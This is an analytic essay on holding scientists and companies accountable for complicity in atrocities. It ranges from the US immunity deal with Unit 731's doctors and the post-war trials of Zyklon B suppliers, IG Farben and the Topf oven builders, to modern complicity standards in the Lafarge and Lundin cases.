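Under the proposal, a new Office of Talent Assessment in the Defense or State Department would identify leading researchers in artificial intelligence, quantum computing and semiconductors, send scouts to them, vet them and bring them to the United States. It would have about 80 green cards a year for researchers and more for their families. Until Congress acts, agencies could use powers they already have. The Defense Department, for instance, uses only about 30 per cent of the 100 visas reserved for its research partners.

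Jeremy Neufeld describes the original programme as a success that "won the space race" and calls targeted recruitment a proven strategy. The one practical lesson he draws from its history is that American recruiters did badly until they copied their allies and sent Germans to approach Germans. He does not mention prisoners, Party membership, Truman's rule or the altered files.

Most of the people he has in mind resemble Arıkan far more than Rudolph, and hiring the inventor of an error-correcting code doesn't require falsifying his file. The omission still matters because of how the new office would vet people. Its criteria would cover research impact, signs of future success and signs that a researcher poses a security risk, but not whether the researcher has harmed anyone. Wev used the same standard in 1948 when he argued that a Nazi past no longer mattered to national security. On that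 narrow question he was probably right about von Braun, who was loyal to the United States for the rest of his life. Von Braun and Strughold would both have passed a loyalty test.

To recruit engineers without granting them impunity, a government would need a different test, given by someone outside the recruiting office. The examiner would ask what the candidate had built, for whom, and what he knew about its use. An engineer who had designed a weapon or a police surveillance system for a repressive government would not be disqualified automatically, but his answers would go on the record. Prosecutors would have access to the file, and no contract would promise protection from them. If the government wanted someone in spite of his record, a named official would have to sign a public waiver and give reasons.

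Under such rules, some candidates would refuse to come, and a rival might recruit them. The loss is probably smaller than Wev feared, because people have other reasons to choose one country over another. Von Braun's group surrendered to the Americans before anyone had offered to clean their files. The work would also be manageable. The JIOA's case files cover about 1,500 people over thirteen years, or roughly 115 a year, and the proposed office would have a staff of 80.

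## Unit 731 and the American immunity deal

American officials promised not to prosecute the doctors of Unit 731 in exchange for the results of experiments the doctors had already done on prisoners. This differed from the US Army's interest in the V-2 engineers, whom it wanted for rockets they had yet to build. No prisoner is known to have survived Unit 731, and the doctors' guilt is not in serious dispute. It is harder to settle how much blame the American officials deserve for the bargain, and whether anything they gained from it could justify it.

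### The unit and its doctors

Ishii Shiro, an army doctor with a doctorate in microbiology, became convinced in the 1920s that Japan needed biological weapons. *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program* (Tsuneishi, 2005) describes how methodically he pursued them. Ishii founded a laboratory at the army's medical school in Tokyo in 1932, and believed he could not develop weapons quickly without human experiments. Japan had just occupied north-eastern China, and he could experiment on people there out of sight. In the autumn of 1933 he opened a trial site in a village south of Harbin, with about ten doctors who all used false names, to find out whether such experiments were feasible and would produce useful results.

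The army made the unit official in 1936 and called it the Epidemic Prevention and Water Supply Department. Its permanent buildings at Pingfan, outside Harbin, were ready by the autumn of 1939. By the end of that year Ishii's network, which included sister units in several occupied cities, had a staff of 10,045.

At Pingfan, university researchers largely replaced the army doctors. The first eight came from Kyoto Imperial University in the spring of 1938. The American historian Sheldon Harris wrote in *Japanese Biomedical Experimentation During the World-War-II Era*, a chapter in a US Army textbook of medical ethics, that the programme's directors gave public lectures at Japan's best medical schools and showed films and photographs of experiments on people. Professors urged their brightest students to join, and nobody raised the question of ethics.

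*Cultural context in medical ethics* recounts that Ishii himself told new staff their work was "completely opposite" to a doctor's duty to cure disease. The doctors therefore cannot claim that they knew no better, or that Japanese medicine at the time had a different standard.

Unit 731's victims, whom the staff called "logs", were mostly Chinese, with some Russians, Koreans and others. Doctors infected them with plague, cholera and other diseases, exposed them to extreme cold and poison gas, and dissected some of them alive.

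By Lepora and Goodin's definitions, the doctors who did this were principals rather than accomplices. But the network also depended on people who may never have watched a prisoner die. Professors at the imperial universities in Tokyo and Kyoto did contract research for it in their own laboratories. Harris thinks that civilian professors generally knew what their colleagues were doing and that few objected. He also quotes an officer of the Japanese military police who sent four arrested men to Pingfan. "I only filed the papers and sent the men to Unit 731," the officer recalled, adding that he had no sense then of being party to a killing. In old age he called himself a war criminal. His part took little effort, but the experiments could not run without a supply of prisoners.

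### How many people died

Tsuneishi counted 850 people who had died in experiments by July 1943, using an American report of 1947 and a list of specimens that one of the unit's pathologists took back to Japan that month. This is the firmest figure for the laboratories, but it is a minimum because it leaves out the last two years of the war and the prisoners killed in outdoor weapons tests. Most specialists accept a total of about 3,000 at Pingfan. Johnson (2021), in *A Scientific Method to the Madness of Unit 731’s Human Experimentation*, similarly uses testimony from a later Soviet trial to give a rate of 500 to 600 deaths a year, or roughly 3,000 to 3,500 over the nearly six years that the Pingfan laboratories operated.

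The unit also attacked Chinese towns. On 27 October 1940, Japanese bombers dropped plague-infected fleas on the centre of Ningbo, a port south of Shanghai, and attacks of various kinds continued until at least 1942. *The United States and the Japanese Mengele* (Reed 2006) gives an estimate of 400,000 deaths from all the attacks together. Counts for single places are far lower, and the sources disagree about some of them.

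| Place | Deaths | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ningbo, October 1940 | 106 | Tsuneishi, from a list that names each victim |
| Ningbo, October 1940 | 99 | Johnson, from a Chinese medical article |
| Changde, late 1941 | at least 500 | Harris |
| Changde, late 1941 | fewer than ten | Tsuneishi |
| Congshan village, August 1942 | 392 of about 1,200 inhabitants | Harris |

Even on the higher counts, the attacks in the table killed about a thousand people. Most of the 400,000 must therefore come from epidemics that spread across whole regions during a long war, and some of those epidemics were natural. In *Global research on Unit 731 medical atrocities*, a survey of seventy years of scholarship, Yang and Wang (2026) warn that Chinese researchers have sometimes mistaken ordinary epidemic records for evidence of attacks and so overstated the toll. Tsuneishi thinks Harris made a similar mistake about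 a plague outbreak in Changchun in 1940.

The true number could still be very large. A Japanese medic captured in 1944 told American interrogators that more than 10,000 Japanese soldiers had fallen ill and more than 1,700 had died in Zhejiang province in 1942, after they entered an area their own side had attacked. There is no comparable count of illnesses and deaths among the Chinese civilians who lived there.

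### How the Americans made the bargain

As the war ended, Ishii's staff demolished the laboratories and the army burned almost all the records. Most of the unit was back in Japan by early September 1945, and American investigators began asking questions that month. According to Harris, US Army intelligence had known since 1943 that the Japanese were experimenting on people. Scientists at Fort Detrick, the American biological weapons centre in Maryland, wanted the results because law and medical ethics barred them from doing such experiments themselves.

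For more than a year, the doctors did not admit to experimenting on people. American officers' reports from November 1945 and May 1946 described the unit's bombs but did not mention its prisoners. Kitano Masaji, who commanded the unit for part of the war, later told Tsuneishi that Japan's chief of intelligence had ordered him to keep quiet about human experiments.

At the end of 1946, the Soviet Union told the Americans that it meant to try cases of human experimentation, and its representatives in Tokyo pressed to interview the unit's leaders. Harris believes that the Soviets mainly wanted the data for their own weapons programme. When the Americans questioned Ishii again, he confirmed the general substance of the Soviet claims and offered a trade. According to *Devil's deal stole justice from dead*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, he promised much more information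 if the Americans gave him and his associates documentary immunity, a written guarantee against prosecution for war crimes. Harris writes that the other leading doctors held out for the same guarantee.

Norbert Fell, a scientist from Fort Detrick, led the new investigation and dated his report 20 June 1947. Two days later, Washington sent a telegram to the legal section of the occupation headquarters in Tokyo. According to the summary in the University of Virginia Law Library's *WAR 80671* (1947), Washington asked for all information on possible violations of the laws of war by Ishii's group, but added that the evidence the section held "does not warrant" charging or trying them. Fell's report described experiments on people, so that could be true only of the evidence the lawyers had been shown. In effect, the scientists were collecting a full account of the crimes while the lawyers had too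 little to bring a case, though the summary does not prove that anyone deliberately withheld evidence from the lawyers.

An Army task force then concluded that the data's value to national security was so great as to "far outweigh the value accruing from 'war crimes' prosecution". BioEdge's *US scientists were “accomplices after the fact” in Japanese doctors’ war crimes* quotes the sentence and stresses that it was scientists who persuaded the Army's lawyers. Harris writes that the highest officials in Washington accepted the doctors' demands.

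The Americans also paid money. In 2005 Tsuneishi found two memoranda from July 1947 in which General Charles Willoughby, the occupation's head of intelligence, protested against new limits on a secret fund. Willoughby listed direct payments to the doctors, food, gifts, entertainment and hotel bills, which came to no more than 150,000 to 200,000 yen. He called this "a mere pittance" for the results of twenty years of research. Reed puts the total at about $2,000 at 2006 exchange rates, though the money bought much more in Japan in 1947.

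Two more American scientists, Edwin Hill and Joseph Victor, finished the last report on 12 December 1947. They wrote that American laboratories could not obtain such information "because of scruples attached to human experimentation", and they hoped that the men who had volunteered it would be "spared embarrassment".

### Tokyo, Nuremberg and Khabarovsk

While the investigators worked, an international tribunal in Tokyo was trying Japan's wartime leaders. The Dutch judge B.V.A. Röling, the tribunal's last surviving member by 1981, learned the facts only that year, when the press took up the story. He complained that nobody had offered the court any evidence of biological warfare, and called it "a bitter experience" to learn that the American government had kept it secret. Yet the tribunal's prosecutors had gathered detailed statements from former members of the unit. Reed writes that papers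 from their inquiry went to President Truman in 1947, and that no record of his response has been found.

Meanwhile, an American court in Nuremberg was trying German doctors and officials for experiments on concentration camp prisoners. It convicted 16 of the 23 defendants and sentenced seven to death. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* describes how the trial produced the Nuremberg Code, ten conditions that experiments on people must meet, including the subject's voluntary consent. Leo Alexander, an American doctor who worked with the prosecution, submitted a first list of six conditions on 17 April 1947, nine weeks before the date on Fell's report from Tokyo.

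The Soviet Union held its own trial at Khabarovsk, in the Soviet Far East, in the last week of December 1949. The court convicted twelve members of the unit, its sister units and the army command above them, and sentenced them to terms of two to 25 years. One killed himself shortly before he was due to go home, and the rest were back in Japan by 1956. China also tried 36 Japanese prisoners in Shenyang in 1956, according to *A New Look at Japan's Unit 731 Wartime Atrocities* (Tatlow, 2015).

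General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the occupation of Japan, dismissed the Khabarovsk case as "false communist propaganda". But the American reports of 1947 described the same sort of experiments, and his own intelligence staff had helped buy the data. There were still reasons to be suspicious of the trial. It lasted five days, Harris considered the defendants minor figures, and the Soviets had clearly hoped to get the data themselves. Western newspapers mostly let the matter drop until 1981, when the journalist John Powell published the story in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

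Valerie Cranmer, in an article summarised by Yang and Wang, disputes the comparison with Nuremberg. She argues that the German and Japanese programmes differed in composition and scope, and that the United States avoided a trial because it could not reproduce the clear legal framework it had used against the Nazi doctors. The telegram of June 1947 gives her argument some support. However, Allied courts elsewhere in the Pacific did try Japanese doctors who had experimented on prisoners of war outside any official programme, so the law evidently allowed such prosecutions. The task force also based its conclusion on the data being worth more than a prosecution, rather than on a weak case.

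The United States hanged German doctors but paid Japanese ones. Howard Brody, Jing-Bao Nie and two colleagues gave two reasons for the difference in a 2014 article in the *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics*, which BioEdge summarises. The first was that the German doctors left thousands of living victims, some of them maimed, who could testify and move newspaper readers, while Ishii's doctors left none. The second was what Brody and his colleagues call wartime exigency, a habit of mind that prizes toughness and treats moral blindness as a virtue.

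That habit cannot be the whole explanation, because American officials in Germany faced the same rivalry with Moscow in 1947 and held the trial anyway. Harris explains that the United States had to compromise with its allies in Europe, but controlled Japan almost alone and could keep the doctors away from the Soviets. It could also keep the results to itself, which would have been impossible after an open trial.

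### What became of the doctors

Ishii lived quietly on a pension until his death in 1959, while some of his colleagues had prominent careers. Naito Ryoichi, one of his closest associates, founded a blood products company in 1951 that became Green Cross, one of Japan's leading drug firms. He hired at least thirty former members of the unit, and Kitano ran the Tokyo branch. Others became professors, deans and university presidents. A stone at the museum in Pingfan lists sixty former members with their later posts, and Tatlow compares it to a Who's Who of post-war Japanese medicine.

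The most troubling appointments were at the Japanese National Institute of Health, which the government set up in May 1947 at the request of the American occupation. Harris reports that from then until 1983 every director but one had served in a biological warfare unit, and that four of the eight directors are known to have experimented on people. Between 1952 and 1956, Kitaoka Masami, who had taken part in wartime human experiments and later became the institute's vice director, infected psychiatric patients in Niigata prefecture with a disease without their consent. Eight of them died, and another killed himself.

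These deaths matter in judging the immunity deal because they came after it, and immunity can contribute to later crimes. Kitaoka had good reason to think nobody would hold him to account. The Americans did not want or plan what happened in Niigata, and Kitaoka might have done it anyway, so their share of the responsibility is small. But officials who had read what these men did to prisoners, and then left them free to treat patients, could have foreseen something like this.

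Harris goes further and connects the unit's ethics to the scandal that destroyed Green Cross, which knowingly sold HIV-contaminated blood products in the 1980s. That link is weak, because companies in France and the United States also sold contaminated products in those years and had no founders from Unit 731.

### Accomplices after the fact

Harris found that ethics played no part in the American decision. The reports support this, but Hill and Victor's remark about "scruples" shows that they knew which rule the Japanese doctors had broken. They made the remark to explain why the information was valuable.

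Jing-Bao Nie, a bioethicist at the University of Otago in New Zealand, argued in the *American Journal of Bioethics* in 2006 that the cover-up was complicity after the fact, which in common law requires the helper to have known of the crime. American officials knew of the killings from the doctors' own accounts. They promised immunity, kept the evidence from the Tokyo court and denounced the trial that did take place. Under Paperclip, officials falsified records to get around a rule, and some could tell themselves that the suspicions against the scientists were unproven, but nobody who had read the 1947 reports on Unit 731 could have thought the same about its doctors.

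Courts often excuse one criminal in order to convict another, and the public accepts this because someone more guilty goes to prison. But Ishii was the most guilty man in the affair, and the Americans did not use what he told them against anyone. Tsuneishi also finds the payments hard to understand, because victors can usually get the defeated to cooperate partly by intimidating them. Ishii did have some leverage, because his staff had burned the records and he could have stayed silent. The Americans could still have offered immunity to his juniors, who knew the details of the experiments better than he claimed to, and put Ishii on trial.

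Nie asked the United States to apologise, condemn the unit's crimes and offer some compensation for concealing them. Yang and Wang report that the replies to him mostly disputed what form the American response should take. Katrien Devolder preferred an official statement and a short report by the government's bioethics commission. Julie Aultman doubted that an apology would mean much compared with acknowledging the victims and teaching the history properly. Nie told Tatlow that an apology would also serve American interests by improving relations with China. The historian Mark Selden said in Tatlow's article that Chinese anger is directed almost entirely at Japan.

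The United States should not wait for Japan to meet its moral obligations before meeting its own. Japan's courts heard lawsuits by Chinese victims between 1995 and 2007, accepted that the experiments and attacks had taken place, and rejected every claim for compensation. In 2006 a foreign ministry spokesman said that the government held no materials on the unit's activities. Tokuda (2020), in *Japan's lack of accountability for conducting research on deadly pathogens*, complained that the government, universities and medical societies still had not formally acknowledged what happened. The United States is responsible for its own secrecy, which helped make that evasion possible. It has done part of what Devolder asked for. In 2007 the National Archives' *Interagency Working Group (IWG)* announced the declassification of 100,000 pages of records on Japanese war crimes, but releasing records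 does not amount to saying that the decision they document was wrong.

### What the data was worth

The officials' defence depends on the data being valuable, and the people best placed to judge disagreed from the start. Hill and Victor wrote that the data had "greatly supplemented and amplified" what was known. Willoughby thought it might prove invaluable. Fell, who had overseen the doctors' written reports, called the results on human beings "somewhat fragmentary", because no experiment had used enough subjects for valid statistical conclusions. In *New Facts about US Payoff to Japan's Biological Warfare Unit 731*, Tsuneishi (2005) argues that the assessments differed because Willoughby's office was about to lose its secret fund and needed a success to show Washington, so it praised the results as highly as it could.

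Tsuneishi thinks that one of the reports the Americans bought records autopsies from the natural plague outbreak in Changchun, although some American scholars have cited it as undeniable proof of experiments with plague. The report identifies the dead by initials, age and sex, whereas the two reports on experimental victims scarcely describe them as people.

Most historians have agreed with Fell. Harris judged the data of minor significance at best, and agreed with Murray Sanders, the first American investigator, that the experiments were crude and ineffective. Till Bärnighausen found that many of them lacked rigour, but made exceptions for the work on tuberculosis, mustard gas and freezing. Tsuneishi's count of the specimens provides a rough check on these judgments. Of the 850 bodies he counted, only 403 yielded medically usable specimens.

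Johnson's 2021 article is the main dissent. Johnson argues from the Khabarovsk testimony that the doctors followed the scientific method. They framed a hypothesis, tested it, sometimes with a control, and used the result to plan the next experiment and eventually the attacks on Chinese towns. Johnson concludes that the Americans got the three things they were hoping for: human data, information on delivery and adequate field trials.

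This shows that the experiments had a method, but not that their results were reliable. One of Johnson's main examples used five or six prisoners. Johnson responds to this objection partly by saying that sample size is not an essential feature of the scientific method. That may be so, but Fell's complaint was about sample size. The evidence that the attacks succeeded comes largely from Ishii and his staff, who had good reason to boast. But in February 1941 Ishii privately told his superior that spreading disease deliberately was harder than he had once thought. Tsuneishi counts even Ningbo, the deadliest of the early raids, as a military failure, and says that the army's general staff lost all confidence in the weapons after the Japanese casualties of 1942.

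Some uncertainty remains, because a report on the human experiments by nineteen of the doctors had still not been found in 2005. But the bargain does not look much better even if Johnson is right. Johnson compares the unit's impunity to von Braun's and concludes that good science could not justify halting the investigation, given what the prisoners had suffered. Holding a trial would not really have meant giving up the data, either. Although American judges had convicted the Nazi doctors, American researchers quickly took up the results of the Nazi experiments and compared the freezing experiments at the Dachau concentration camp with records of downed American pilots. A trial in Tokyo would have put the American monopoly on the data at risk, because the Soviets might have learned what the Americans had learned, which was not very much if Fell was right.

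### Whether using the data compounds the wrong

The argument for using the data is that once it exists, refusing to read it doesn't bring anyone back, and a doctor who could treat frostbite better with it would struggle to explain the refusal to a patient. The argument against is that using it rewards the people who did the experiments and treats their victims as material a second time. It might also encourage future experimenters to think that good enough results will earn forgiveness.

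The strength of these objections depends on how the user got the data. A researcher who reads the Dachau figures after the trial gives the doctors nothing, and their convictions make it hard to mistake use for approval. The Americans in Tokyo gave Unit 731's doctors money and freedom in return for the data, so their use of it cannot be separated from the reward. They also wanted the data for a weapons programme, so the argument that it could help patients does not apply. During the Korean War, North Korea and China accused the United States of using germ weapons that resembled Ishii's. The United States denied it, and Johnson finds no conclusive scientific evidence for the charge.

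The secret immunity deal could encourage only people who knew of it, and until 1981 those were mostly the doctors themselves. It did encourage them, since they went on publishing. During the war, members of the unit had disguised their human subjects as "monkeys" in scientific papers. In 1950 and 1952 Yoshimura Hisato, later president of a medical university in Kyoto, published frostbite papers based on his experiments on people at Pingfan in a Japanese physiology journal. Scientists who cited such papers without knowing their origin did nothing wrong, but anyone who cites one now can find out, and should at least tell readers how Yoshimura got his results.

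## German companies that supplied the camps, and the courts that judged them

The German firms that supplied the concentration camps did business with the SS during the killing, whereas the doctors of Unit 731 sold their results after it had stopped. Some of the firms' products had ordinary uses, and when Allied courts tried their managers, the managers usually pleaded ignorance. The judges had to decide what a supplier must know to be guilty and what would prove that he knew it.

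### The Zyklon B case

Zyklon B was an insecticide based on prussic acid. German forces used it to kill lice in barracks and clothing, and the SS used it to murder people in gas chambers, above all at Auschwitz. A Hamburg firm, Tesch and Stabenow, was the exclusive agent for it east of the River Elbe. The firm took the orders, and the manufacturer shipped the gas directly to the customer.

In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three of the firm's men: Bruno Tesch, its owner; Karl Weinbacher, his deputy, who ran the business while Tesch travelled, up to 200 days a year; and Joachim Drosihn, the senior gassing technician. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Zyklon B Case* (1947), they were charged with supplying gas used to kill Allied nationals in the camps, "well knowing that the said gas was to be so used". The prosecutor argued that supplying the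 gas with that knowledge was itself a war crime, and did not claim that the men wanted anyone to die.

The direct evidence that Tesch knew people were being gassed came from his own office. A former bookkeeper, Emil Sehm, testified that in autumn 1942 he had read a travel report in the firm's files. According to Sehm, army leaders told Tesch in the report that burying the Jews they shot was becoming unhygienic. Tesch proposed gassing people as his firm gassed vermin, and offered to train the SS. A stenographer, Anna Uenzelmann, said Tesch had told her that the SS was gassing human beings, and that he had seemed as shocked as she was. Tesch denied everything. Nobody produced the report, and Sehm had burnt his note of it the next day on a friend's advice.

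His lawyer also argued, as suppliers of dual-use products still do, that selling a material with legitimate uses was not a war crime. He added that even if Tesch had known something, that would not be enough to convict him. The judge advocate, who advised the three officers on the court about the law, did not adopt this view. He told them they had to be sure that the SS had gassed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, that the firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew its purpose.

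The case against Weinbacher was circumstantial, because no witness said that he had seen the report or discussed the killings. He had full access to the books and earned a commission on profits, and Auschwitz had been the firm's second-largest customer in 1942 and 1943. The judge advocate asked whether a man in that position would have failed to notice the deliveries. Weinbacher's lawyer had already argued that killing people took far less gas than killing insects, so the murders would hardly have shown in the figures.

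The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher, and the British hanged them. It acquitted Drosihn, a subordinate technician. The judge advocate had said that Drosihn could not be guilty, whatever he knew, unless he could have influenced or prevented the deliveries to Auschwitz. Drosihn had testified that he once told Tesch he had seen things in the camps that were contrary to human dignity.

Tesch's lawyer asked for mercy, arguing that the SS would have achieved its aims without him. The court sentenced him to death despite this replaceability argument. The verdict on Tesch looks sound if Uenzelmann told the truth. The verdict on Weinbacher is much less secure, because it depended on what a competent businessman must have noticed.

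### IG Farben and the limits of inference

Two years later, an American court at Nuremberg considered the same gas and refused to draw that inference. The defendants were 23 senior managers of IG Farben, Germany's largest chemical company. Farben owned 42.5 per cent of Degesch, the firm that controlled sales of Zyklon B, and five members of Farben's managing board, three of them defendants, had sat on Degesch's eleven-member board.

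The Nuernberg Military Tribunal accepted that Degesch had supplied large quantities of gas to the SS for mass murder. But it held that a director could know the volume, and know that the gas was going to concentration camps, without knowing why. The gas was also an insecticide, which crowded camps with poor sanitation needed. The Degesch board met rarely and received uninformative reports. Its manager, Gerhard Peters, testified that in the summer of 1943 an SS officer had told him of the extermination programme and sworn him to secrecy on pain of death, and that he had told none of the directors. The judges acquitted the directors on this charge.

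Peters was a compromised witness. German courts later convicted him over the gas, then acquitted him in 1955. However, the American judges had the better argument about the volume of gas delivered, because large deliveries were consistent with delousing. Unlike the Nuremberg prosecutors, the Hamburg prosecutors had testimony that the defendant had been told about the killings.

The Nuernberg Military Tribunal reached a different result on forced labour. Farben had used prisoners to build a synthetic rubber and fuel plant at Auschwitz. The directors pleaded necessity, arguing that the government had set their production quotas and allocated the workers. The majority accepted this defence for most of Farben's factories, even though the directors had known about the forced labour there. It rejected the defence for Auschwitz because the company had acted on its own initiative. The tribunal found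 that nobody had compelled Farben to choose that site, and that the supply of camp labour was one reason for choosing it. The managers also knew how the SS treated the prisoners.

The court convicted five IG Farben defendants over slave labour and nine over the plunder of property in occupied countries, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Subsequent Nuremberg Proceedings, Case #6, The IG Farben Case*. One man was convicted of both, so thirteen received prison sentences, of between eighteen months and eight years, and the other ten went free. The court acquitted all 23 of planning aggressive war, so arming Hitler was not enough by itself to convict an industrialist.

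Judge Paul Hebert dissented on forced labour. In an opinion published with the Nuernberg Military Tribunal's judgment, he wrote that Farben had "willingly cooperated and gladly utilized each new source of manpower". He thought it irrelevant that the directors would have preferred German workers, because they had wanted to meet the quotas, which they had largely set themselves. He agreed, with evident discomfort, to the acquittals on aggressive war. Some defendants had ordered the destruction of important company records, and he suspected that the complete files might have changed the result.

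The historian Lindner recounts in *A History of the I.G. Farben Trial* that both sides attacked the judgment. Former managers complained of victors' justice, while the lead prosecutor, Josiah DuBois, thought the sentences "light enough to please a chicken thief".

### The oven builders

The engineers of J. A. Topf and Sons could not have used the insecticide defence. The Erfurt firm made brewing equipment and furnaces, and built crematorium ovens for Buchenwald, Auschwitz and other camps. Kurt Prüfer designed multi-chamber ovens that could burn bodies faster and with less fuel than civilian models. His colleague Karl Schultze designed the ventilation for gas chambers at Birkenau, the largest part of the Auschwitz complex. In autumn 1942 another engineer, Fritz Sander, applied on his own initiative for a patent on a furnace that would burn corpses continuously on an industrial scale.

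Topf's letters show what its staff understood. In March 1943 the firm wrote to the Auschwitz construction office about finding devices to detect traces of prussic acid. Cremation does not require such devices. Prüfer, who visited the camp repeatedly, told Soviet interrogators after the war that he had known since spring 1943 that the SS was gassing innocent people there and burning them in his ovens. Confessions made in Soviet custody deserve suspicion, but this one is consistent with the firm's letters.

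Sander told the interrogators that he had thought it his duty to use his knowledge to help Germany win the war, just as an aircraft engineer did. On his own account of the facts, the comparison fails because an aircraft can serve a lawful war, while a furnace for continuously burning murdered civilians has no lawful use.

Topf was not under much pressure either. SS orders brought in only about two per cent of its turnover, so the firm could have done without them, and a Berlin competitor, Kori, also built ovens for camps. The engineers could therefore argue that they were replaceable, but this argument is weak because Prüfer and Schultze were solving problems for Birkenau that the SS could not solve alone.

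Sander died in Soviet custody in 1946. Two years later the Soviet authorities sentenced Prüfer, Schultze and the firm's production manager to 25 years each, without a public trial. Prüfer died in prison in 1952. One of the two owners, Ludwig Topf, killed himself in May 1945. His brother Ernst Wolfgang moved to the west, where prosecutors investigated him but never brought him to trial.

### Dehomag and the punch cards

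Dehomag, a German subsidiary about 90 per cent owned by IBM, supplied machines that sorted records about people. The machines read punched cards, on which each hole stood for a fact about a person, such as age, occupation or religion. A clerk could use them to count or pull out every card with a chosen combination of holes. Dehomag leased the machines rather than selling them, so its staff maintained them and customers kept buying its cards.

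Dehomag processed the 1933 census in Prussia, which recorded religion. The 1939 census also asked about the religion of each person's grandparents, which the Nazis used to decide who counted as a Jew. At a factory opening in Berlin in 1934, Dehomag's head, Willy Heidinger, compared the firm to a doctor examining the German people cell by cell, and said it was proud to help Hitler in this work.

In *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001), the American journalist Edwin Black argued that IBM's punch-card technology made persecution much faster, and that the company's head office in New York knew enough about its customer to be complicit. IBM's president, Thomas Watson, accepted a medal from Hitler's government in 1937 and returned it in 1940. Black thought the Holocaust would have happened without IBM, with pen and paper, but more slowly.

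His best-known evidence is a comparison between the Netherlands, where about 73 per cent of Jews died, and France, where about 25 per cent did. Dutch officials had a well-organised punch-card operation. In France, René Carmille, who ran the national statistics service and secretly worked for the Resistance, made sure his machines never produced a list of Jews. The Germans arrested him, and he died at Dachau in 1945.

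Historians, among them Henry Ashby Turner and Michael Thad Allen, objected that Black had greatly exaggerated the importance of the machines. German police drew up deportation lists mostly from local residents' registers and from membership records that they forced Jewish communities to hand over. In Poland and the Soviet Union, where most of the victims lived, the killers needed no census. The difference between the Netherlands and France also has other explanations. Germans administered the Netherlands directly, and the country had an unusually complete population register with identity cards and few places to hide. The French government often collaborated but still had some power to delay deportations.

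These objections refute the claim that punch cards explain the death toll. They do less to clear Dehomag, because the deaths were not the only wrong. Germany had driven Jews out of the civil service by 1934, so a firm that tabulated religion for that government could foresee discrimination even if it could not foresee murder. How much IBM's New York headquarters knew and controlled after the war began is still disputed. IBM said that it had lost control of Dehomag and that most of the records had been destroyed or lost.

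No criminal court tried Dehomag or IBM over the machines. Survivors sued IBM in the United States in 2001 but withdrew the case within weeks to avoid delaying a German compensation fund. A Roma group sued in Switzerland, where the highest court ruled in 2006 that the claim had come too late.

### Knowledge or purpose

The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia looked to the post-war trials, including the Zyklon B case, for a definition of aiding and abetting. In its 1998 judgment against Anto Furundžija, a Bosnian Croat commander, it held that the helper's act must have a substantial effect on the crime and that he must know it assists the crime, a requirement called the knowledge standard. The help does not have to be indispensable, but it must be more than trivial. Drosihn's acquittal in the Zyklon B case had applied a similar idea to a man who could not affect the deliveries.

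The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, has stricter wording. Article 25(3)(c) covers anyone who assists "for the purpose of facilitating the commission of such a crime", including by providing the means. Lawyers disagree about how much that phrase requires. Suppose a man rents trucks to an army unit, learns that it is using them to take prisoners to be shot, and renews the lease because he wants the rent. He is guilty under the knowledge standard, but not if "purpose" means wanting the prisoners dead. Under a middle reading, which requires only that he meant his trucks to help with the transport, he may well be guilty.

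Article 25(3)(d) of the treaty also covers people who contribute to a crime by a group with a common purpose, and they need only know that the group intends the crime. In 2014 the court used this provision to convict Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, for helping to arm the attackers of a village. The court can try only individuals, not companies.

The legal standard a court chooses can decide a case. In 2009 an American appeals court considered a civil suit against Talisman Energy, a Canadian oil company accused of helping Sudan's government attack civilians around its oilfields. Talisman had paid royalties and improved airstrips that the military used. The court required proof that Talisman acted with the purpose of helping the attacks, found none, and ruled for the company. Cisco, which makes network equipment, has litigated the same question in American courts over its work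 for the Chinese police.

Suppliers of general support are harder to judge. In 2013 the Yugoslavia tribunal acquitted Momčilo Perišić, the head of the Yugoslav army, who had supplied the Bosnian Serb forces, because his aid had not been specifically directed at their crimes. Another panel of its appeal judges rejected that requirement the next year. Requiring specific direction would protect almost any seller of general-purpose equipment, but if knowledge were enough, a supplier of fuel or bread could be convicted. Courts must therefore also ask whether the aid contributed substantially to the crime, which is an imprecise test.

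### Lafarge and Lundin

The French cement company Lafarge kept a factory running in northern Syria during the civil war, until the Islamic State captured it in September 2014. Lafarge paid the armed groups that controlled the roads so that it could move staff and materials. On 13 April 2026 a Paris court convicted the company, four former executives and four others of financing terrorism. The payments to the Islamic State and two other groups came to 5,593,897 euros, according to the court's summary (Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, *16e chambre correctionnelle*, 2026).

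The Paris judges in the Lafarge case based liability on what the defendants knew. They found that the defendants knew where the money was going, though they plainly did not share the groups' ideology, which the offence does not require. The judges rejected the defence's claim of extortion because the emails showed none. *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026) reports that they also said the company could have closed the factory. Similarly, the court rejected the plea of pressure over Farben's plant at Auschwitz because the company had been free to choose.

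Bruno Lafont, the former chief executive, received six years in prison. The court also convicted two security managers who had advised on the armed groups and checked that payments went through. Unlike Drosihn, they had worked on the wrongful transaction itself. Lafarge's fine for financing terrorism was 1.125 million euros, the legal maximum and about a fifth of what it had paid the groups. Lafarge shares a separate customs fine of 4.57 million euros with the four executives. The company and all eight individuals have appealed, according to Global Cement's *Lafarge to appeal conviction for financing terrorist groups in Syria* (2026).

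French judges are still investigating Lafarge for complicity in crimes against humanity, a separate offence from financing terrorism. An appeal court dropped the complicity charge in 2019 because Lafarge had paid to keep its factory open, not to take part in the crimes. The Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, overruled it in its *Decision* (2021). It held that an accomplice need only know that the main perpetrators are committing or will commit such a crime and that his help facilitates it. He need not belong to the group or approve of its plan. The judges reasoned that a stricter rule would leave many accomplices unpunished, although their combined help makes such crimes possible. Cossart, Kiefer and colleagues, who work for the organisations that brought the complaint, welcomed the ruling in *Multinational Lafarge Facing Unprecedented Charges for International Crimes*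 (2022) because a company can no longer use its commercial motive as a defence.

Lafarge's knowledge was unusually easy to show because the minutes of a September 2013 security meeting recorded that it was becoming hard to operate "without having to negotiate directly or indirectly" with networks that the United States classed as terrorist. The Hamburg court, by contrast, had only witnesses' memories of Tesch's travel report.

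The Swedish case concerns the same Sudanese war as the Talisman suit. Ian Lundin and Alex Schneiter, former heads of Lundin Oil, are on trial in Stockholm for complicity in war crimes. Prosecutors say the company asked Sudan's government to secure a possible oilfield, knowing this meant seizing the area by force, ThePrint reported when the trial opened. Both men deny the charges. Prosecutors are seeking prison sentences of ten years for Lundin and six for Schneiter.

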